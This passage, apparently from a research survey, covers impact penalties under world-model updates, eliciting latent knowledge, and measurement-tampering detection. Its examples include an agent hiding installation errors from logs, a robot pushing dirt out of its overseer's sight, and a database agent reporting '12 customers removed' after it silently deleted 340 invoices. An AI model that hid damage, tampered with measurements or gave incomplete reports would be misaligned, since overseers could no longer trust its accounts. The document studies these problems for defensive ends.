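For instance, suppose the agent has a variable for the rug but can't see the floor, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the box is on the rug. If it is right about the odds, Ana, who can see the floor, will reject about 30% of these pushes. An agent that fits a penalty proportional to its belief will learn an average penalty of 3, from which it can work out that a push over the rug has a penalty of 10. An agent that treats any rejection as a prohibition will avoid every push that might touch the rug. Contradictory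 feedback is also a weaker sign of a missing feature than when the agent could see everything it represented, because some contradiction is now expected. A rejection rate of 60% would still suggest that the agent has the wrong odds or that Ana also objects to something else.

Naiff and Goel recommend testing the existing penalties in small simulated worlds with imperfect models. One room would be enough to compare the definitions discussed here. It would contain a switch in a cabinet, a vase, a rug that the agent's model omits, and a camera that the agent can turn away. Researchers would record the damage and how often the agent turned the camera. If the calculations above are right, a squared penalty on belief will make the agent turn the camera away before passing the vase, a penalty on expected change will not, and neither will keep the rug clean.

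## Carrying a penalty over to a new world model

A designer who finds that the box-pushing agent has no variable for the rug can retrain its world model on recordings that include dirty rugs. The new model may represent the rug well, but the agent's penalties, permissions and baselines still refer to the old model. The designer has to carry them over, and some ways of doing so leave the rug unprotected even though the agent can now represent it.

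### What an update breaks

A learned penalty is a function of the old world model's latent state. Retraining the encoder changes what each number in that state means, even if the state still has the same number of entries. A number that used to rise when a vase broke might now vary with the lighting. The old penalty function will still run on the new numbers, so the designer won't see an error even though the result is now meaningless.

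The new model may also keep different variables. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sorts latent states by their purpose, such as prediction, planning or memory, and each purpose determines what the latent state retains and discards. A designer who replaces a model built for memory with one built for planning could lose a variable that the penalty relied on.

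New variables have no permission status, so an agent that follows the method of Zhang and colleagues will treat them all as locked. This protects the rug, but it can stop the agent from moving at all if the new model includes the dust on the agent's wheels, since moving could disturb the dust.

Features that the new model adds may also have no baseline. Suppose the agent dirtied the rug last week, before the update. If the designer uses the first state after the update as the baseline, the baseline includes the dirty rug, and cleaning it counts as a change. A stepwise baseline doesn't require a record from before the update, but it doesn't penalize the agent for earlier damage.

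In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it replaces its model and its goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it needs a new way to evaluate the temperature. People have similar crises. Naiff and Goel mention that someone who loses their religious faith may stop regarding private blasphemy as a high-impact act.

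### The same act with a different penalty

A penalty for lost options depends on how finely the agent's model divides up the world, so it may not avoid this problem, even though the agent can recompute it from any model.

In the room with ten positions, the agent had 20 states, and dirtying the rug put 10 of them out of reach, for a relative reachability penalty of 0.5. Suppose the new model distinguishes nine shades of dirt. The agent can turn any shade into any other by rubbing the rug, but it still can't clean it. There are now 10 clean states and 90 dirty ones, so the penalty is

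$$\frac{10}{100}=0.1.$$

The update raises the threshold above which the agent takes the long route from $\beta=4$ to $\beta=20$. With $\beta=10$, the agent therefore switches to the short route, although neither the rug nor the task has changed.

Raising $\beta$ doesn't solve this. The table adds a vase that the agent can break but not repair, which doubles the number of states. It also includes a model that distinguishes nine textures of clean rug instead of nine shades of dirt. The agent can switch between these textures until the rug gets dirty.

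| What the model distinguishes | States | Penalty for dirtying the rug | Penalty for breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and dirty | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean and nine shades of dirt | 200 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Nine textures of clean, and dirty | 200 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

To restore the rug's protection after the model learns the shades of dirt, the designer would have to multiply $\beta$ by five, which would also make the agent five times as cautious about the vase. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that the range of useful penalty weights can be small and hard to find safely, so the designer may have little room for such adjustments.

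Attainable utility is even more sensitive in this example. With a random reward for each state and no vase, the average loss from dirtying the rug falls from 0.043 to about 0.001. The SafeLife version has another weakness in that retraining its encoder would replace the auxiliary reward.

Turner, who led the work on attainable utility, once listed properties that an impact measure should have. One was that the same actions with the same effects should receive roughly the same score however the agent represents them. He no longer endorses grading measures by that list, but the rug example went wrong because the measure violated this requirement.

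The requirement should still allow the penalty to change when the agent learns new facts. If the agent learns from the new model that dirt rots the floor and makes some positions unreachable, the penalty should rise. The fall to 0.1 is a mistake because the agent has learned only finer distinctions and is no more able to clean the rug than before.

Designers may not be able to prevent such changes by fixing the level of detail in advance. Lindner and colleagues point out that an advanced system might benefit from changing its own features to predict better. The designer would then have no control over how fine those features are.

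### Dividing the old weights among the new states

Relative reachability gives every state a weight of $1/|S|$, which is why adding states changes the result. Naiff and Goel write this kind of penalty in a more general form:

$$\sum_r w_r\, f\bigl(V_r(b_t)-V_r(s_t)\bigr).$$

Here $V_r$ measures how well the agent could achieve auxiliary reward $r$ from a given state, $f$ determines how gains and losses count, and $w_r$ is the weight on that reward. In relative reachability, each auxiliary reward is for reaching one state.

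The designer can therefore preserve the total weight under a refinement by dividing each old state's weight among the new states that replace it. Each dirty state had a weight of 1/20, so each of its nine shades gets 1/180, while the clean states keep their 1/20. Dirtying the rug then incurs a penalty of $10/20=0.5$ again. The new penalty matches the old one exactly if the agent can move freely among the shades and distance doesn't count. If distance counts, the steps between shades change the penalty slightly.

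Dividing the old weights doesn't by itself settle how much weight a new variable should have. Suppose the original model contained only the ten positions, each with a weight of 1/10. If one update adds clean and dirty, and a later one adds the shades, dividing equally each time gives a penalty of 0.5. If a single update adds all ten conditions of the rug, each condition gets a tenth of its position's weight, and the penalty is 0.1. Both routes produce the same model, so the designer has to decide how much a clean rug matters instead of leaving it to the order of the updates.

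### Translating new states into old ones

Dividing the weights requires a map that assigns each new state to an old one. If the features are named, a designer can write this map by hand. De Blanc proposes a way to compute it from the structure of the old and new models.

His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one. The method has three steps.

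1. Look for a map $\mu$ from new states to old ones and a map $\nu$ from old states to new ones. Both may be uncertain, assigning probabilities to several states.
2. Choose the two maps so that each model can stand in for the other. To predict an action's result in the new model, for example, one translates the state into the old model with $\mu$, applies the action there, and translates the result back with $\nu$. The maps should minimize the total error

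$$\sum_x \bigl[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\nu T_0^x\mu)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\mu T_1^x\nu)\bigr]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\mu)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\nu),$$

where $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between corresponding columns.

3. Evaluate each new state by translating it with $\mu$ and applying the old utility function.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. A program started with random mappings between the old and new models and improved them through small changes. The best mapping from ten runs matched the ends of the corridor correctly and assigned the middle square about equally to the two old inner squares. With this mapping, the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end.

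The result is sensible, but the example is tiny, and de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. A latent state of 4,096 numbers would have more than $10^{1200}$ possible values even if each number could only be 0 or 1. The method also assumes that the sensors and actions stay the same, so it can't handle a new camera.

Matching the old and new world models by structure alone can leave the translation between them ambiguous. Suppose the agent can flip a switch but never sees its position. Swapping "on" and "off" throughout the model changes none of its predictions, so a map that swaps them scores as well as the correct one. With the swapped map, a penalty for leaving the switch on could become a penalty for leaving it off.

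A designer could try to avoid translating the penalty by defining it on sensor readings, which have the same meaning in both models as long as the sensors stay the same. De Blanc rejects the equivalent solution for goals because the designer cares about the world, and an agent may manipulate a signal that only represents it. The trick with the photograph of the vase would defeat such a penalty.

Translation also preserves the old model's omissions. If the old model represented only positions, $\mu$ must map a clean rug and a dirty rug in the same place to the same old state. The translated penalty for dirtying the rug is therefore 0, however well the new model represents the dirt.

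### Keeping the old model as a critic

The designer can also keep the old encoder, world model and penalty running alongside the new system. The agent plans with the new model and the old one scores each plan for side effects, so nothing has to be translated. This requires the sensors and actions to stay the same. The scores also depend on predictions from a model that the designer had reason to replace, and a more capable agent may consider plans unlike those in the old model's training data. Scoring the actual camera images after each action avoids the prediction errors, but any damage from that action has already happened by then.

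Naiff and Goel suggest a related design, in which people rate the impact of the agent's actions and a separate classifier learns from their ratings. They see this as a way around the problem of updates, because training the classifier doesn't alter the world model. But if the classifier takes the model's latent states as input, any later retraining of the model will still break it. The classifier would have to use inputs that updates don't change, such as raw images. Naiff and Goel also caution that a model might learn to exploit the classifier's errors.

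An old critic has the same gaps as a translated penalty. The table shows how much each method penalizes the agent for first dirtying the rug, in a room without a vase.

| Method | Old model had clean and dirty, new one adds shades | Old model had only positions, new one adds clean and dirty |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute with equal weights | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Divide the old weights equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
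| Translate the old penalty | 0.5 | 0 |
| Keep the old model as a critic | 0.5 | 0 |
| Use the larger of the old and recomputed penalties | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Using the larger of the old and new penalties is a good temporary measure, but it means an update can never correct an old penalty that was too high.

### Refitting the penalty from stored records

Refitting a learned penalty can recover distinctions that the old world model missed, which translating the penalty cannot do. The agent learned an average penalty of 2 from Ana's feedback on ten pushes, because the old model represented them all identically. If the designer stored the camera images, the new encoder can distinguish the two pushes over the rug from the other eight. Refitting then gives a penalty of 10 on the rug and 0 elsewhere, without further feedback from Ana.

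This requires the raw images, the actions and the individual pieces of feedback. If the designer stores only the old latent states, the ten pushes remain indistinguishable. The starting images are just as useful, because the new encoder can compute from them whether the rug was clean before the agent arrived. The drawback for Ana is that somebody has to keep pictures of the inside of her home.

Refitting can fail even with complete records if the old feedback never separated two things that the new model distinguishes. Suppose the new model has separate categories for mud and spilled water, but every dark patch in the recordings was mud. Ana's rejections would then fit a penalty for mud and a penalty for any dark patch equally well.

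### When a concept splits

Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of problem *model splintering*. A refined model separates situations that the old one treated as the same, as when a new theory of gases distinguishes a litre of nitrogen from a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure. This is harmless if all natural extensions of a concept or reward agree. A reward splinters when several natural extensions match it in the old situations but conflict in the new ones. The remedy, which *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) calls concept extrapolation, is to extend a concept safely from the context that defined it to a more general one.

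Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction whose waste is mostly toxic over one that releases only harmless gases such as oxygen. If a new model distinguishes the two kinds of waste, translating the old penalty preserves the fault, because both still count by mass. To correct it, somebody has to tell the system which kind is harmful.

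The system can choose what to ask by looking for cases where possible extensions of the penalty differ. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains a network with two outputs that both fit the old labelled data but rely on different features in new, unlabelled data. It then requests labels to choose between them, and in its standard setting 16 labels were enough to identify the better output. In the rug example, one output might penalize any dark patch and the other only mud. They would differ on water, so the agent would show Ana a push through a puddle and ask whether she minds.

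This approach needs new recordings in which mud and water occur separately, and a user who can tell them apart. It fails if neither output matches what the user wants. The experiments tested classifiers, so they provide no direct evidence about side effects.

Ana may also have no settled opinion about a distinction she has never considered. *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes extending people's preferences in the way they would want them extended, for example consistently and simply. If several extensions remain plausible, the system should adopt a conservative mix of them. For instance, the agent could avoid both water and mud until Ana answers, which would add two pushes to each delivery.

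### Variables that different models should share

Designers could carry a penalty over more easily if they could tell in advance which variables a new model will keep. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a relevant result about latent variables, which a model uses to explain what it observes. The temperature of a gas is an example. If two observations each reveal the same fact, and a model's latent variables explain everything the observations have in common, then those variables must determine the fact. Otherwise, the observations would have something in common that the variables don't explain.

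Dirt on a rug is a promising case because it persists. Suppose photographs from Monday and Tuesday each show whether the rug is dirty. Any new model that fully explains what the two photographs have in common must contain enough information to determine whether the rug is dirty, even if it uses different variables.

The result also holds approximately. Let $\varepsilon_{red}$ be the uncertainty about the dirt that remains after seeing one photograph, and let $\varepsilon_{med}$ measure how far the model falls short of explaining what the two have in common. The uncertainty about the dirt, given the model's latent variables, is at most

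$$\varepsilon_{med}+2\varepsilon_{red}.$$

If half of all rugs are dirty, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If each photograph leaves 0.08 bits and the model explains everything the photographs share, at most 0.16 bits remain.

One objection is that a learned encoder discards detail to save space, so it doesn't explain everything. This is a serious problem for rare damage. If only one rug in 100 is dirty, the initial uncertainty about whether a rug is dirty is 0.08 bits. A model that ignores the dirt but explains everything else falls short by at most that amount, so the bound allows the model to contain no information about the dirt.

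Another objection is that the theorem assumes both models make the same predictions, while designers usually retrain a model to change its predictions. Wentworth and Lorell can reply that the models need to make the same predictions only about the two observations in question. An update that improves predictions about doors may not change predictions about the rug.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that even when the guarantee holds, two agents still have to work out which of their concepts correspond. A designer could find these matches by training a probe on the stored photographs. The theorem is therefore most useful for choosing which variables to attach a penalty to. A variable that several separate observations reveal is more likely to survive an update than one that depends on a single sensor reading.

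### Checks after an update

The designer should keep a file of every known accident and every push that Ana rejected, with the raw images and actions, and replay it after each update. The new penalty should still be higher for these actions than for the alternatives she accepted. The designer also has to run the new planner in a simulator with the rug on the short route, because the planner may now choose plans that are not in the file.

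Lindner and colleagues recommend similar tests for designing penalties in general. In their example, a designer runs a trading system on historical data and then on deliberately extreme inputs. For the box-pushing agent, extreme inputs could include a rug of an unfamiliar colour or a poorly lit room.

Next, the designer can compute the old and new penalties for the same set of stored actions. If every penalty has fallen by the same factor, changing $\beta$ will correct the drop. If the rug penalty has fallen by a factor of five and the vase penalty hasn't changed, the designer needs to adjust the weights.

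This comparison should include the original version as well as the latest, because small changes accumulate. Ten updates that each lower a penalty by 10% leave 35% of it. Armstrong's account gives another reason to return to the original data. Suppose a first update carries Ana's objection over as a penalty on dark patches, and a second update separates mud from water. The penalty looks unambiguous when compared only with the first update, but the original recordings fit a penalty on mud just as well.

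Finally, the designer should list every variable that lacks a permission, a baseline or any feedback. With named features, the designer can do this by comparing two lists. With learned latent states, the designer can again ask people to compare pairs of images, choosing pairs that the old encoder placed close together and the new one places far apart. If the difference is dirt on the rug, the agent needs to ask Ana about it, and the earliest image of her room can supply the baseline. Pairs that the old encoder separated and the new one merges are just as important, because they may show that the update has removed a variable that an existing penalty depends on.

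## Effects that neither the agent nor its overseers can see

People who compare images can notice dirt that a world model leaves out, but only if the dirt shows in the images. So the remedies for a side effect depend on who can see it.

| Who can see the effect | Example | Available remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and human | Dirt on a rug that the agent represents | Asking permission, learning a penalty from feedback |
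| Only the human | Dirt on a rug that the agent does not represent | Looking for conflicting feedback, adding the feature, changing the room |
| Only the agent | Dirt under a sofa, which the robot's underside camera records | Penalizing lost options, getting the agent to report the dirt, checking for tampered measurements |
| Neither | A colourless residue from the robot's wheels that slowly rots the rug | Independent instruments, delayed audits, small trials, comparison groups |

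An agent or overseer can receive data about an effect without seeing the effect. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its lidar readings to a person. Both have the same data, but the person can't interpret it, so the drone may estimate the shapes of nearby objects much better than the person can. An effect on those shapes would belong in the third row.

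When only the agent can see an effect, a penalty for lost options can still prevent it, but the designer can't check whether the penalty worked. If Ana's ratings also shape the agent's behaviour, they reward whatever looks clean to her.

### Asking about what only the agent can see

Suppose one end of the rug lies under a low sofa. The robot's underside camera records the dirt there, but Ana sees only the other end. She could ask the robot whether the rug is dirty. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the problem of training a capable agent to answer such questions honestly. It is called *eliciting latent knowledge*, where "latent" means hidden from the person asking.

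Friedl and colleagues call an answer $y$ about a variable $Y$ honest if the agent's own model $\mathcal M^A$ rates it at least as probable as any other answer $\hat y$, given the agent's observations $o$:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal M^A}(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ \Pr_{\mathcal M^A}(Y=\hat y\mid o).$$

Ana can reward only the answers she can check, so she trains the robot on rugs she can see. An agent that reports its own best estimate does well on these rugs, and so does one that predicts what Ana would conclude. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls the first a direct translator and the second a human simulator. Their answers can differ for the area under the sofa, because the human simulator answers "clean" whenever Ana would think it is clean.

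Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under that feedback is a simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator is perfect during training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, since both kinds of agent earn the same reward. The second result doesn't establish how likely that is. It applies to training that doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another, so it may not apply to a method that examines an agent's internal workings.

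Earlier work cited in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives some reason to try, because it recovered information about whether statements are true from language models' internal activations, without labels. The paper proposes training a model under several levels of oversight quality, then asking it at deployment to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. The model would have to extrapolate beyond the best evaluator it trained with, but it could instead learn to predict that evaluator's answers.

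*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tests ways to extract secrets from models trained to keep them. Methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs could extract some of the secrets. But each model learned its secret in a single round of fine-tuning, which may not resemble how models acquire secrets in longer training. The researchers could also check the answers because they knew the secrets, while Ana can't check because she can't see under the sofa.

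Eliciting latent knowledge would not help with the original box-pushing agent. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the questioner share the same variables, but this agent has no variable for dirt, so it has no belief about dirt to report.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Instead of asking the robot, Ana could rely on several measurements, such as a photograph and a moisture reading. The robot might then make all of them look good without keeping the rug clean. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) calls this measurement tampering. In their announcement of the paper, Roger and colleagues treat it as a special case of eliciting latent knowledge, because an agent that has tampered with the measurements has information that its overseer lacks.

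They built four text datasets. In one, a short program acts on a vault containing a diamond, and three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. Some programs replace the diamond with an equally hard rock and overwrite the other two measurements. The detector trains on simple examples whose measurements are correct and on more difficult ones whose measurements may be false, without being told which are false. Its score is the probability that it rates a random genuine success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

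One technique for detecting tampering learns from failed attempts, which leave the measurements disagreeing with one another. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a probe to recognize the disagreements from the model's internal state, and applied the probe to examples where every measurement looked good. It beat simple baselines on three of the four datasets but remained far from perfect on two of these. On the fourth, where the task was to tell whether programs that pass their tests are correct, simple baselines did better. The researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves, so the results don't show how well the probe would catch tampering that an agent had learned.

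Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a broader approach that flags any unusual internal activity. They trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. The detectors were given examples of normal behaviour on easy questions and had to flag use of the faulty rule on harder questions with unfamiliar names. One detector, which also used unlabelled test examples, had an average score of 0.94 on a Mistral model but only 0.79 on a Llama model. For Llama, many scores on tasks other than arithmetic were close to chance. Detectors that lacked those test examples, and so would have to catch a problem the first time it arose, did modestly worse on average.

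Even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when tampering is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of runs with tampering and wrongly flags 10% of runs without it. If one run in 100 involves tampering, only one in 12 flagged runs will be a true case. That many false alarms is acceptable if a person can inspect each flagged run, but not if nobody has a way to find out what happened.

A reader of the LessWrong post *Benchmarks for Measurement Tampering Detection* objected that people can't construct robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks. The objection is stronger for side effects, because nobody sets up even one measurement for an object they haven't thought about, such as a rug.

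### When feedback rewards appearances

An agent can hide damage without having a separate goal of deceiving anyone. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a person compares pairs of runs and the agent learns a reward from the choices. The paper assumes that the agent sees the whole state, while the person sees only part of it and guesses the rest.

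Let $G(\vec s)$ be the true total reward of a run $\vec s$, and $G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)$ the total that the person expects after seeing the visible part. Standard training maximizes the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. The person can err in either direction:

$$E^+(\vec s)=\max\bigl(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)-G(\vec s)\bigr),\qquad E^-(\vec s)=\max\bigl(0,\,G(\vec s)-G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)\bigr).$$

$E^+$ is overestimation and $E^-$ is underestimation. Lang and colleagues compare the agent's policy with the truly best one. The agent's policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average $E^+$ and also looks better to the person. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average $E^-$ but also a lower true reward, so the agent gave up too much reward to correct a bad impression. Suppose that what the person sees depends only on the state, without random noise, and that the truly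 best policy isn't also best by the feedback. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that is best by the feedback but not truly best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

In their example, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and may then try to install a further package. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure subtracts another 1 because the person dislikes concealment. The person reads only the log, which looks the same whether the agent hid a failure or stopped after the drivers. "Suspicion" in the table is the probability the person assigns to a hidden failure after seeing such a log.

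| Chance of success | Suspicion | Average reward | Stop after the drivers | Try, logging errors | Try, hiding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | True | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | As it looks to the person | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 90% | True | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| 10% | 90% | As it looks to the person | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

When an installation has an even chance of succeeding, logging errors is best, but the feedback favours hiding them. When success is unlikely, the agent should stop, but a suspicious reader would take the short log as a sign of hidden errors. The agent therefore attempts the installation anyway, to show that it is not hiding any.

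Making the person more suspicious solves only one of these problems. Once suspicion exceeds about 83%, hiding errors no longer looks better than logging them. But when the chance of success is 10%, no level of suspicion makes stopping look best, so above 83% the feedback still favours a pointless attempt.

For the household robot, pushing dirt under the sofa would be deceptive inflation. Interrupting every delivery to show Ana a clean floor could be overjustification.

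Lang and colleagues also trained agents with an algorithm that accounts for what the person can't see. It found the best policy in three of four simulated cases, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, the feedback didn't contain enough information to rule out hiding errors. The algorithm also has to be given the person's beliefs, which would be hard to specify for a real user. A more practical option they mention is to combine easy, partial evaluations with a few complete ones that take more effort. For the robot, somebody could move the sofa after a random sample of deliveries.

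### Side effects on what people believe

Pushing dirt under the sofa also leaves Ana believing that the rug is clean. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change the objective didn't specify in what people or other agents know or believe. This definition concerns the beliefs of everyone except the agent, whereas the penalties discussed earlier apply to changes in the agent's own beliefs.

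*Epistemic Side Effects* describes three kinds. An agent can create a *false belief*, for instance by moving something without telling its owner. It can cause *ignorance*, as when somebody changes your password and you no longer know how to log in. It can also create a *true belief* that does harm, for instance by revealing a surprise party. In a talk with the same title, McIlraith (2023) argues that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because nobody can inspect another person's beliefs. People also can't report a false belief while they hold it, as they could report a broken vase.

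To avoid some of these effects, Klassen and colleagues have the robot consider how well a person will do in the world it leaves behind. The robot's reward for its last step is

$$\alpha_1 r+\gamma\,\alpha_2\,\mathbb E_V\bigl[V(h,s)\bigr],$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $\gamma$ is a discount factor, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are weights. $V(h,s)$ is the total reward the person can expect. It depends on the true state $s$, which determines what will happen to them, and on their observations $h$, which determine what they will do. The average is over the goals and habits the person might have.

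The experiment takes place in a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal and a person comes in afterwards. The person can't see inside closed cupboards. The table shows how much reward the person loses because of the robot.

| Situation | Robot ignores the person | Robot assumes the person sees everything | Robot models what the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wants the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
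| Person wants the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person wants the dishes but checks only one cupboard | Task fails | 0 | 0 |
| Floor is wet and a sign warns of it | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| An open cupboard would reveal expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the first three situations, the robot that models the person's view returns everything to its original cupboard, where the person expects it. In the fourth, it walks around the warning sign, while the robot that assumes the person sees everything knocks the sign over because it expects the person to notice the wet floor anyway. In the last, the robot that models the person's view closes the cupboard, because the person would see the food but not that it had expired, and their true belief that there was food in the cupboard would lead them to eat it and become ill.

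These demonstrations used a tiny world in which the robot could see everything, and the researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand. A 2022 workshop version, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, suggests that a robot could estimate those policies by simulating people with different goals, if it has information about what people can observe. The method also doesn't account for false beliefs that never lower the person's reward. If Ana never looks under the sofa and the dirt doesn't affect what she does, the robot has no incentive to correct her.

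### What is left when nobody can see the effect

Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators around 1930 because these gases were neither poisonous nor flammable. Nobody using a refrigerator could have detected what CFCs would do to the ozone layer. Molina and Rowland (1974), in *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes*, worked out from chemistry that ultraviolet light would break the gases down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Each chlorine atom survives the reaction and can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

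Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin then reported in *Large Losses of Total Ozone in Antarctica Reveal Seasonal ClOx/NOx Interaction* (1985) that October ozone above the Halley Bay research station had fallen by about a third since the late 1950s. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The case shows what the remaining remedies can and cannot do.

Independent instruments are the most important means of detecting these effects. The ozone record at Halley Bay began in the 1950s, well before anyone suspected CFCs, so it provided a baseline from before most of the damage. For a household robot, the equivalent would be photographs, air samples and measurements of the rug's strength taken before the robot arrives. Keeping raw data is also important. A satellite had also measured the low ozone values, but its processing software flagged them as probable errors. Scientists could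 later confirm the loss because the readings still existed.

People can also use an instrument to infer something it doesn't measure directly. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, somebody could discover the residue from the robot's wheels because a rug wears out unusually fast. This works only if the unseen change affects something people already measure and they have a good idea of what is normal.

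Delayed audits can catch slow damage, but the agent keeps working in the meantime. If a company's robots make 100 deliveries a day and the first audit is after 30 days, they will have made 3,000 deliveries by then. If the damage takes a year to appear, that audit will find nothing. A clean first result is therefore not final, but the company can keep samples and repeat the audit later.

A small deployment limits how much damage can occur before an audit, which makes it useful even when nobody knows what to look for. However, it can't reveal harm that appears only at scale. For example, the CFCs from one refrigerator had no measurable effect on the ozone layer. It is also hard to confirm that an unknown effect can be reversed. People could stop making CFCs, but some of the gases already released stay in the atmosphere for about a century.

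Comparison groups can reveal a difference before anyone has identified its cause. A company could randomly choose which homes get a robot, then compare how many rugs need replacing in homes with and without one. But detecting small differences requires large groups. If 5% of rugs need replacing without a robot and 8% with one, the company would need roughly 1,050 homes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The comparison also fails if the effect spreads to both groups. CFCs mixed throughout the atmosphere, leaving no unaffected air for comparison. Scientists found a partial substitute in 1987 by flying an aircraft into the ozone hole, where levels of a reactive chlorine compound rose sharply as ozone levels fell.

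### Estimating how many kinds of effect are missing

A designer who keeps a record of side effects can estimate how often new kinds will turn up. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* and credited to Alan Turing. If the record contains $N$ effects, and $n_1$ of them belong to kinds that occur only once, the chance that the next recorded effect is of a new kind is about

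$$\frac{n_1}{N}.$$

Suppose the record contains 40 effects, and 6 of them are each the only one of their kind. The estimated probability that the next effect will be of a kind not yet in the record is $6/40=0.15$. This is because if one of the 40 effects were removed at random, there would be a 6 in 40 chance that its kind was missing from the other 39. The removed effect can stand in for the next one as long as future effects arise independently and under the same conditions.

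The estimate depends on how finely the designer sorts the effects, because counting scratches and dents as one kind could reduce the number of singletons. It also doesn't measure how serious a new kind of effect would be. Still, it can help a designer decide whether to extend a trial. If an estimated 15% of newly recorded effects would be of a new kind, the trial has probably been too short.

The calculation covers only effects that the instruments can register. Suppose a fraction $h$ of all side effects are of kinds that leave no trace in the record. Every one of those is of an unrecorded kind, so the chance that the next effect of any sort is new to the record is

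$$h+0.15\,(1-h).$$

This is 0.15 if $h$ is 0, about 0.58 if $h$ is one half, and about 0.92 if $h$ is 0.9. The 40 records are compatible with all three values of $h$, and more records from the same instruments wouldn't distinguish between them. A thorough record of refrigerator accidents in the 1960s might have contained many leaks, fires and electric shocks, with no kind appearing only once. The estimated chance of a new kind would then have been 0, even though CFCs were already accumulating in the atmosphere.

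## How language-model agents damage software state they have not read

In software, a single command can change thousands of records that neither the agent nor its user has looked at. Language-model agents routinely issue such commands when they edit files, query databases and configure servers. Like the box-pushing agent, they can cause damage because the description they act on omits part of the true state. But their description is text instead of a fixed list of features, and they can usually add to it by reading more.

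### The context window as a representation

A language model chooses each action using general knowledge from its training and the contents of its context window, such as the user's request, standing instructions and the output of earlier commands. The general knowledge is the same on every computer, so information about a particular computer has to come from the context window. Two systems are aliased if they have given the agent the same text so far. The agent is then as likely to take a given action on one system as on the other.

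A language model has words for almost everything, unlike the box-pushing agent, which has no variable for the rug. It can explain how invoices relate to customers, but it has to run a query to find out whether a particular customer has any. When the context window doesn't contain the answer, the model assumes what is typical. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an agent that kept guessing the location of a user's home directory and tried to work on files that did not exist. Commands like that usually fail with an error, but if the guess had matched somebody else's directory, the agent could have changed the wrong files without warning.

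An agent's context window can lack part of the current state because the agent never read it, because the software that runs the agent later dropped or summarized the text, or because the state changed after the agent read it, leaving outdated text in the window. A more knowledgeable model may be better at working out what to look up, but it still has to read the current state.

### Twelve customers and 340 invoices

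Suppose a small company asks an agent to remove customers who have not logged in since 2022. The table follows the agent's work.

| Step | What enters the context window | What happens in the database |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lists inactive customers | 12 rows with names and login dates | Nothing changes |
| It deletes those rows | "12 rows deleted" | 12 customers and 340 invoices disappear |
| It lists inactive customers again | No rows | Nothing changes |
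| It reports to the user | "I removed 12 inactive customers" | Nothing changes |

The invoices disappear because of a cascade rule. Each invoice contains its customer's number, and the designer set the database to delete a customer's invoices along with the customer. The database counts only rows deleted from the table named in the command, so it reports 12.

Neither the context window nor the agent's report contains anything false. The agent checked its work, but only by looking at the customer table, which it had already read.

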